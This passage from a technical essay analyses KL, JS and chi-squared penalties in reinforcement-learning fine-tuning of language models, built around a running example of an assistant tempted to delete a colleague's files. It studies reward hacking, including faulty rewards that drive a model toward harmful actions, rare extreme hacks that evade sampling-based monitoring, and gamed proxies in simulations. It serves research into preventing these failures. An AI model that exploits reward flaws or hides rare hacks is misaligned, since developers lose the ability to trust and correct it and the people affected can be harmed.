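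| β | Harm rewarded, reverse KL | Harm rewarded, forward KL | Concern unrewarded, reverse KL | Concern unrewarded, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 50% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% | 0.0005% | 0.92% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.00000002% | 0.48% |

(The second and third columns give the share of harmful actions, and the last two the share of concerns.)

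Forward KL is far better than reverse KL at keeping the assistant raising concerns. At β = 0.1, the assistant still raises a concern in about one in 110 requests, compared with about one in 200,000 under reverse KL. But forward KL is worse at preventing the harmful action at every penalty strength except the weakest, where both penalties fail.

The two penalties differ because they weight outputs by different models' probabilities. Forward KL uses the reference model's probabilities, so the harmful action's own term has a weight of one in a million and hardly matters. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the other outputs becoming rarer. If the harmful action reaches a share h, the forward KL is about −ln(1 − h). Raising the share from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 0.001 nats, which at β = 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.0001, while the gain in reward is 0.001. Raising it to 90 percent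 brings the penalty to 2.3 nats, or 0.23 of reward, for a gain of 0.90. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own outputs, so the harmful action's log-ratio counts more as the action becomes more common.

Under forward KL, it also makes almost no difference how rare the harmful action was. When β is well below 1, the best model takes the action with probability of about 1 − β, whether the reference does so once in a million requests or once in a billion. At β = 0.1, the probability is still 90 percent even if the reference never takes the action. This is possible because a forward-KL penalty lets probability move to outputs the reference never produces when their reward is higher than that of any it does produce, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. Under reverse KL, the best model never takes an action that the reference never takes, because doing so would make the penalty infinite.

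The formulas also limit how much training can change an output's probability. If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, then under reverse KL no output's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(Δ/β), which is about 22,000 for Δ = 1 and β = 0.1. Under forward KL, no output's probability can fall by more than a factor of 1 + Δ/β, which is 11 for the same values, but there is no limit on the factor by which a very rare output's probability can rise. Forward KL is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly fears losing existing behaviour, but it offers little protection against a new behaviour that the reward overvalues.

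These figures describe the end point of perfect training, which a real run may not reach. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and a run of 100,000 sampled answers has about a 90 percent chance of never sampling an action with a probability of one in a million. A run with the wrong penalty may therefore look safe because it was short.

### "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering"

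Textbooks often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. A mode is a peak in a distribution, which can represent one way of solving a problem. The terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the target has two peaks and the fitted curve can have only one, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising forward KL spreads it over both. Many researchers have concluded that the reverse-KL penalty causes the loss of variety they see after reinforcement learning.

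GX-Chen and colleagues object that this picture holds only when the fitted curve is too simple to match the target. A flexible model such as a language model can match a target with two peaks, and minimising KL in either direction leads it to do so. Whether the trained model has two peaks then depends on whether the target does. As the derivation above shows, maximising reward with a reverse-KL penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to g, but using a forward-KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target. Intuitions about minimising forward KL therefore do not carry over to using it as a penalty.

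Their main tool is a formula for the relative probability of two outputs under g:

ln[g(a)/g(b)] = ln[q(a)/q(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

If two outputs have the same reference probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output about 10^43 times as likely. If two outputs have the same reward, their probability ratio stays as it was in the reference, whatever β is, and this also holds under forward KL. In the folder example, plain and reworded answers with equal rewards remain at two to one.

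When the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at exactly one value of β. In a toy problem, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the preferred output would switch at β = 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. For the harmful action and the plain answer, the same calculation gives 1/ln(0.60/0.000001) = 0.075, which is why the table changes so sharply between 0.1 and 0.05.

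When some papers say that a KL penalty prevents collapse, they mean only that it keeps probabilities above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model gives every action some probability if the reference does. In the folder example at β = 0.05, reverse KL leaves the three harmless responses a combined probability of only 0.2 percent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability.

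### Does forward KL preserve variety in practice?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the main experimental case against reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Bird dataset to write database queries in SQL, rewarding queries that returned the correct result. They tested the models on Bird, on Spider, which covers other databases, and on mathematics. Their main measure is Pass@16, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

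GRPO, one of the baselines, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DAPO is a variant that allows larger updates and uses a different sampling scheme. Neither had a KL penalty here. The reverse-KL run added one to DAPO's settings. The last two rows of the table are for the researchers' own method, described below.

| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, average |
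|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Rehearsal, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

(The mathematics column averages six tests, with between 8 and 64 attempts per question.)

All the methods improved accuracy on a single attempt and reduced Pass@16. The two directions of KL were nearly tied on Bird, but forward KL was 5 points ahead on Spider and 12 on mathematics. In a separate test, Li and colleagues started from a model that could write solutions in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most of its answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the variety. They conclude that reverse KL is a primary cause of this loss of variety.

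The paper's own table contains some evidence against this. The fairest comparison for the reverse-KL run is DAPO, since the two share their other settings. Adding reverse KL to DAPO raised Pass@16 by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider, but lowered the mathematics average by 4.2. So the penalty reduced the loss of variety on database queries and did harm only on mathematics, the more distant subject.

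The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs also differ in more than direction. Before training, the researchers had the original model attempt every question eight times. They set aside the 2,248 questions that it answered correctly at least six times and stored a correct answer to each. Forward KL applied only to these stored answers, so the model was free to change on the other 6,710 questions. The reverse-KL penalty applied to newly sampled answers on all the questions. Minimising forward KL on stored answers is the same as ordinary supervised training on them, and Li and colleagues describe it as a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps practising what it could already do. Keeping only correct answers also changes the reference, since the model no longer has to stay close to the original's mistakes.

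The runs with α-divergences help to separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of rehearsing stored answers. These divergences lie between reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1, and the runs used the same stored answers and penalty strength. On Spider, Pass@16 rises from 80.1 at α = 0.2 to 82.5 at 0.5, 83.6 at 0.8 and 85.7 with forward KL. The run nearest to reverse KL does no better than reverse KL without stored answers, so the direction seems to account for the gain here. On mathematics, the run at α = 0.2 scores 57.9, compared with 48.5 for reverse KL without stored answers. That gain is about three quarters of the improvement from forward KL, and it seems to come from rehearsal.

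This comparison is still not clean, because nobody ran reverse KL on the stored answers and an equal penalty strength does not mean an equal pull under different divergences. Strength matters a lot, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 with JS on the stored answers lifted Spider Pass@16 from 80.8 to 84.1. The choice of questions to rehearse matters about as much as direction does. With JS at the higher strength, different selections gave scores between 84.1 and 90.3. Rehearsing every question gave the highest score but lowered single-attempt accuracy on Bird to 57.4, below GRPO. For each method, the researchers also chose the best of three training runs by its Pass@16 on Bird, so the table may overstate how well all of them perform.

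The results on mathematics training are mixed too. Forward KL with rehearsal scored higher than reverse KL on both models that Li and colleagues trained, but reverse KL still improved one of them. Llama's average over several attempts fell from 55.1 before training to 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL.

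### Whether the two papers conflict

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the best possible model under each penalty, but this cannot explain the drop in Pass@16. Suppose the reference solves a question with probability 0.05, which gives it a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The success formula above gives the best model under reverse KL with β = 1 a success probability of 0.125, which raises the chance over 16 attempts to 88 percent. A smaller β would raise both figures. A model that reached the optimum on every question would never have a lower Pass@16 than the reference, even if it used only a few kinds of solution. The losses that Li and colleagues measured must come from something else, such as imperfect training or changes that spread from the training questions to others.

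GX-Chen and colleagues have evidence of their own that training can miss the target. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random choice between 1 and 2 and rewarded either answer equally. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Their formula explains a preference for 1, because equal rewards preserve the original ratio, but not the runs that ended up on 2. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes that training reinforces the first successful answer it finds and then stops exploring, which would explain those runs. The paper attributes this to reverse KL and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL. However, it measures forward KL to a target built from rewarded answers, while a forward-KL penalty measures it to the reference, so the paper doesn't show that the penalty should change direction.

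*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the rehearsal in Li and colleagues' method may be necessary for forward KL to work well. It splits each KL into three parts: changes in how often the model is correct, in its mix of correct answers, and in its mix of wrong answers. Reverse KL weights the changes in the two mixes by how often the trained model is right or wrong, while forward KL weights them by how often the reference model is.

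On a hard question, the reference model might answer correctly 2 percent of the time and the trained model 90 percent. Reverse KL then gives a weight of 0.90 to preserving the reference's mix of correct answers. Forward KL gives that only 0.02, and gives the other 0.98 to preserving the mix of wrong answers, so a full forward-KL penalty would do little to keep correct answers varied on such questions. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying forward KL only to correct answers on questions that the model has mastered.

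The two papers are therefore compatible on most points. Forward KL on stored correct answers helps a model keep what it could already do, which agrees with the limit on losses derived above. The evidence doesn't show that reverse KL causes the loss of variety, or that switching to forward KL without rehearsal would bring the same benefit.

### Changing the reward instead of the direction

If the target has too few peaks, a developer can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It sets a reward threshold for good answers and picks as an anchor the good answer z with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then receives the reward

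R(z) + β ln[q(z)/q(y)]

The extra term exactly offsets how much rarer y is than z in the reference, so all good answers are equally likely under the target. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the example, with β = 0.1, the reworded answer would get a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069, which would make it as likely as the plain one.

In the random-number task, many of the MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat and scored its answers with a reward model they had not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the original model, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct answers rose from 4.0 for the original model to 4.1 with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL. But a measure of how much the answers differed in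 meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.186 and 0.193, respectively, about as far as with ordinary training. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4 percent more high-scoring molecules than an existing method at the lower of two quality thresholds, but the molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

Under MARA, the reference no longer keeps an output rare once that output passes the threshold. Suppose a poorly designed reward gives 1 to the plain answer, the reworded answer and the harmful action, and 0 to raising a concern. With an ordinary reverse-KL penalty, the harmful action stays at about one in a million because all three have the same reward. With MARA, it gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 600,000 = 1.33, and each of the three has a probability of one third under the target. In practice, the action could receive the bonus only after training had sampled it. The method suits tasks where a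 reliable check determines what counts as good, but it is risky where the reward is only a rough proxy.

*SAGE* also keeps the penalty but adjusts its reference where the model is uncertain and several approaches look plausible, so that less common ones have a better chance. According to the paper, a KL penalty can favour approaches that already dominate, but removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward.

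### Does KL predict forgetting?

The experiments on forgetting that Lambert reports come from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). *RL's Razor* compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a robot task and, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and measures forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without an explicit KL penalty.

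The R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier comes from a small image-classification network, which the researchers used because they could train it to completion many times. It learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and they measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Lambert describes forgetting as directly proportional to KL, but the researchers fitted a quadratic curve. In the small network they also compared other predictors:

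| Measured on the new task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forward KL ranks first, but its lead over reverse KL is small and comes from one small network. The lead of both KLs over measures of change inside the network is much more convincing.

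Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the model learning from its own answers. They compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained the model on its own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers moved less in KL and forgot less, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. When the researchers gave the small network supervised labels chosen to minimise KL, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The size of the KL movement therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

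Their theory uses reverse KL instead. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that under certain conditions reinforcement learning ends at the model closest to the original in reverse KL among those that always succeed. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes the mismatch and provides a parallel result for forward KL. If the original model succeeds 25 percent of the time, the closest model that always succeeds keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions. Its reverse KL from the original is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives the wrong answers that the original gave. Forward KL can predict forgetting only because real training stops before it removes wrong answers completely.

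Which model is closest also depends on the reward. In the folder example with the disk-space reward, the closest model that always earns full reward always deletes a colleague's work. Its reverse KL is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A tendency to stay close to the original model therefore does not replace a penalty when the reward is wrong.

Later work sets conditions on the result. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model with one old skill and one new one, training by reverse KL preserves the old skill when the target explicitly includes it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the loss of reward on an earlier task in terms of the KL measured on that task. This bound is a guarantee, whereas KL on the new task is only a predictor, but it requires prompts from the earlier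 task. Shenfeld and colleagues consider that impractical for a general model, which has too many earlier skills to test.

Reinforcement learning can still cause considerable forgetting, as Li and colleagues found when training on SQL reduced performance on mathematics. They counted successes over many attempts, which can reveal a loss of variety that ordinary accuracy misses. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why KL on a new task should predict damage to old ones, and that they have not tested the largest models.

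### Who keeps the KL term

Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty, and the choice sometimes depends on the subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of the leading open-weight models of its time, keeps the KL term in its GRPO objective but varies its strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. Mathematical answers are easy to check, so a model has fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem, and there is less reason to keep it near the reference. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard sequence of supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation from a teacher model, and credits essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments. Its account of the algorithms refers to "well-established practices", which could mean training with or without a KL penalty.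 Palmyra x6, discussed earlier, was trained with a KL penalty.

Papers from 2026 differ just as much on whether to use a KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes a KL term but sets its strength to zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses GRPO with neither a penalty nor a reference model. The image-generation study in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* keeps the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a strength of zero, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, and all models that always earn full reward are equally good. Which of these models training reaches then depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

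A KL term in a published formula may also serve to keep updates stable without holding the model near its original behaviour. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term in tasks that give a reward only at the end, and that the error grew as training went on. These models trained from scratch, and the penalty compared each one with the recent version that had generated the training samples, so the reference moved with the model. To know what a penalty protects, a reader of a training report needs the reference, the direction and the strength for each domain, and how the developers estimate KL, which can change what they penalise (see "How estimating KL from samples changes what is penalised").

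## Choosing a penalty when the reward is wrong

Reward hacking becomes possible when the proxy reward overvalues something. In the folder example, a reward for free disk space fully rewards deleting a colleague's work, and only the penalty keeps the assistant from doing it. How well a penalty prevents this depends on how fast it grows as an output becomes more common than in the reference.

For an f-divergence, moving a little probability to an output adds that output's reward to the expected reward and β × f′(t) to the penalty, per unit of probability moved. Here t is the output's probability ratio and f′ is the slope of the function f. Perfect training keeps moving probability until no further move increases the expected reward minus the penalty. The table lists f′ for the non-negative forms of f from the first section.

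| Measure | f′(t) for t above 1 | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln t | 2.30 | 6.91 | none |
| Forward KL | 1 − 1/t | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| JS | ½ ln[2t/(1 + t)] | 0.299 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Total variation | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | 18 | 1,998 | none |

At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 outweighs the penalty for making the harmful action more common until the divergence's slope reaches 10. Chi-squared reaches that slope when the harmful action is 6 times as common as in the reference, and reverse KL when it is about 22,000 times as common. Forward KL, JS and total variation never reach it. Under forward KL and JS, the harmful action therefore becomes more common until the harmless outputs are so rare that the penalty for reducing them further outweighs the reward. Under total variation, the model ends up producing only the harmful action.

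### The best models under JS and chi-squared

Wu and colleagues give the best model for any f-divergence whose slope meets a technical condition. If h is the inverse function of f′, then

p(y) = q(y) × h((R(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas for the two KLs in the previous section are special cases.

For JS, setting ½ ln[2t/(1 + t)] equal to (R − λ)/β and solving for t gives

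t = E/(2 − E), with E = exp(2(R − λ)/β)

E must be less than 2, so λ must be greater than the highest reward minus 0.347β. When the harmful output has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, λ is almost exactly at this limit for any β below 2.89. The reference probability of each harmless output is then multiplied by 1/(e^(2/β) − 1). At β = 0.1 this factor is two billionths, so the probability of the harmful output is almost 100 percent.

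For chi-squared, the same steps give

t = 1 + (R − λ)/(2β)

or zero where this is negative. As long as no output reaches zero, λ is the average reward under the reference, which is almost 0 here. The harmful action therefore becomes 1 + 1/0.2 = 6 times as common, a share of 0.0006 percent. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward. If the reward for the harmful action doubles to 2, its share rises to 0.0011 percent under chi-squared, but from 2.2 to 99.8 percent under reverse KL.

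The table also covers the second faulty reward from the previous section, which gives 0 for raising a concern and 1 for everything else.

| β | Harm rewarded, JS | Harm rewarded, chi-squared | Concern unrewarded, JS | Concern unrewarded, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.00015% | 0.76% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.0002% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.0006% | 0.00000001% | 0 |
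| 0.05 | almost 100% | 0.0011% | almost 0 | 0 |

(The second and third columns give the share of harmful actions, and the last two the share of concerns.)

Chi-squared keeps the harmful action far rarer than the other measures do, but it lets the concerns disappear once β falls below 0.45. Its slope at t = 0 is only −2, so the penalty for dropping an output altogether is limited. It also only weakly penalizes increases in outputs that are already common. If only the reworded answer earned a reward of 1, its share would rise from 30 to 100 percent at β = 0.1.

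The same β sets different penalty strengths under different divergences, so a developer could raise β for JS. At β = 3, the JS penalty holds the harmful action's share to 0.0037 percent. But if the reward for that action rises from 1 to 1.1, its share jumps to 7.6 percent, because the reward now exceeds the maximum JS penalty. A bounded penalty can protect against reward hacking only if the developer knows the largest reward an output could earn.

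### How errors in the reward carry over

The same slopes show how sensitive the trained model is to small errors in the reward. If λ stays fixed and an output's reward is wrong by a small amount ε, its log-probability is wrong by (ε/β) × 1/[t f″(t)], where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The factor 1/[t f″(t)] is 1 for reverse KL, t for forward KL, 2(1 + t) for JS and 1/(2t) for chi-squared. For an output that is 1,000 times as common as in the reference (t = 1,000), the same reward error changes the log-probability 1,000 times as much under forward KL as under reverse KL, about 2,000 times as much under JS, and one two-thousandth as much under chi-squared.

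Wu and colleagues build this factor into a general theory of RLHF with f-divergence penalties. They study training that repeatedly collects new preferences between the model's own answers and updates the reward estimate. They prove that the total shortfall after T rounds grows only like the logarithm of T for one of their two algorithms, and that the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T for the other. Both results hold for every divergence that meets the technical condition. The first bound includes the factor's largest value as a multiplier, which is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL, and at least 1 for forward KL. In simulations with ten possible actions, the mixture also came closer to its best model than reverse KL did.

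The theory assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards and that informative feedback keeps arriving. It measures the shortfall in the true reward minus the penalty. It therefore describes how quickly a model recovers from errors that new data can correct, and a reward that stays wrong needs a different analysis.

### Rewards with very large errors

The faulty rewards above never exceeded 1. Learned reward models often have no fixed ceiling, so a rare answer might receive an enormous score by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. It finds that whether a KL penalty still leads to good outcomes depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error larger than x falls as x grows. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

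Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is x⁻², for x of at least 1. Under the reference, errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A trained model puts 0.001 of its probability on those outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, since each of those outputs scores at least a million too high. The reverse KL is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.020 nats

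At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.002 and the gain in reward is 1,000. Putting one millionth of the probability on errors above a billion gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, such a model is no more useful than the reference.

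The conclusion reverses when the error is light-tailed. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its average by at most 0.2, and raising it by 1,000 would take 500,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best model's utility grow without limit. If error and utility follow independent bell curves of equal spread, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility.

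The heavy-tailed result shows that bad models with a low KL exist, but training may not find them. An ordinary run would not sample outputs that occur once in a trillion tries. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. They consider the problem more likely when developers cap the KL or adjust β to hit a KL target, because a model then gains most by making its rare hacks more extreme. Such hacks would also be hard to spot. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, points out that the model matches the reference almost all the time, so a sample of its actions may look normal.

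Chi-squared penalizes the trade far more heavily. In both versions of the example it is about a million (0.001²/10⁻¹² in the first), so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 100,000, far more than the gain. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the average error to the error's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of chi-squared. This limit applies only if the standard deviation is finite, which for a power-law tail means falling faster than x⁻². With a tail of x^(−1.5), a model that puts 10⁻¹³ of its probability on errors above 10¹⁶ gains at least 1,000 with a chi-squared of only 0.01.

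A limit on the maximum divergence works even then. If no output may become more than ten times as common, the worst a model can do in the x⁻² example is choose only from the tenth of outputs with the largest errors, which raises the average error from 2 to 6.3. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests such a limit and compares it to a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.

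### What people have measured about reward tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of the Pythia model's scores and of Starling's scores for the Llama text looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, although the result from one standard estimator was consistent with a light tail.

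Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The most effective one they found was so improbable that a model using it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the researchers do not rule out more effective ones. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

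These results imply that optimising a reward model harder should not make answers worse if its errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimisation does make them worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. They describe a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but varies widely for ordinary answers and not at all for excellent or terrible ones. Picking the highest scores then selects ordinary answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

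Later papers extend the theory of heavy-tailed rewards, but they add little evidence that deployed reward models have heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL limit fails. At order 2, this is a limit on chi-squared. The class covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for any positive θ, but not the power-law tails in the example above. In their experiments, they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attacked them with chosen tokens. Penalties of higher order then kept the proxy closer to a trusted reward than KL did.

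*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the reward tail separately for each prompt, which is impossible with a pooled sample. But its rewards have a maximum of 1, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many answers score near that maximum. A developer who reads that a reward is heavy-tailed needs to check which meaning applies.

Capping the reward removes the unlimited gains. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce a new error when the true goal has a heavy tail. A trading agent with a capped reward, for example, would ignore very large gains and losses. A cap also doesn't solve the disk-space problem, since a reward of 1 was enough to cause it.

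### A guarantee from chi-squared

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. They define reward hacking as the case where training on the proxy leaves the model with less true reward than the reference. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but training on it leads the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway and traps the cars on the ramps.

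Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement. With every gain measured in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]/r

Chi-squared here compares the occupancy measures of the two models, and the trained model must not reach any state or action that the reference never reaches. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most the square root of chi-squared. Any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²) times that bound must therefore come from an increase in the true reward.

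For example, if the correlation is 0.9, the proxy gain is 0.5 and the chi-squared is 0.998 (as for "rare harm"), the remainder can account for up to √(0.19 × 0.998) = 0.435 of the 0.5 gain. That leaves 0.065, and dividing by 0.9 gives a guaranteed true gain of about 0.07 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder could account for up to 0.865, which is more than the whole gain, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

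In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst of all the true rewards that fit the known correlation. This gives a slightly better limit, 0.073 in the example. Their method trains the model against that worst case, and in their experiments it achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### What the guarantee covers

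The folder example shows how accurate the theorem can be and what it leaves out. Suppose the true reward is 1 for either way of doing the job, 0 for raising a concern and −10 for the harmful action. The proxy differs only in giving the harmful action +10. Because the reference takes that action only once in a million requests, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.998. A model trained on this proxy with no penalty would still take the harmful action every time.

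For "rare harm", the proxy rises by 0.030 standard deviations and the theorem's lower limit on the true change is −0.037. The true change is also −0.037, so a developer who used the limit would correctly reject this model.

However, using this recommendation requires knowing the correlation. A developer who estimates it from 10,000 requests to the reference has a 99 percent chance of not seeing the harmful action. If the action doesn't appear, the two rewards agree on every sampled request, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the recommended penalty strength is zero.

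The guarantee also covers only average reward. Suppose the developer does know the correlation and maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of chi-squared, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. The best model drops all concerns, which raises the average of the chosen true reward from 0.90 to 0.998 and so satisfies the guarantee, but it also takes the harmful action 169 times as often as the reference.

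### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in the traffic simulation and four other environments. In the pandemic simulation, a model sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out political downsides. In glucose control, a model gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patients' health. The RLHF test uses a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The last environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

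They compared KL with chi-squared, and penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy measures. An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so they trained a second network to distinguish one model's visited states and actions from the other's, and used its output to estimate the probability ratios. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
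|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
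| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In glucose control, the choice between actions and occupancy mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Penalising actions left patients slightly worse off than the reference did, at −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared. Penalising occupancy achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, and the results for the two divergences differed by only 1.3. The proxy encourages slightly smaller doses of insulin. Each dose stays close to what the reference would give, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. An action penalty counts only the small changes in dose, whereas an occupancy penalty also counts the unusual glucose levels.

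The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Using chi-squared instead of KL made a large difference only in the tomato grid. In RLHF, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a gap smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties based on states but not actions, and with these KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulation (−10.24 against −10.68).

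All these scores use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer with only a proxy could not identify that strength, so it may matter more that chi-squared and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths.

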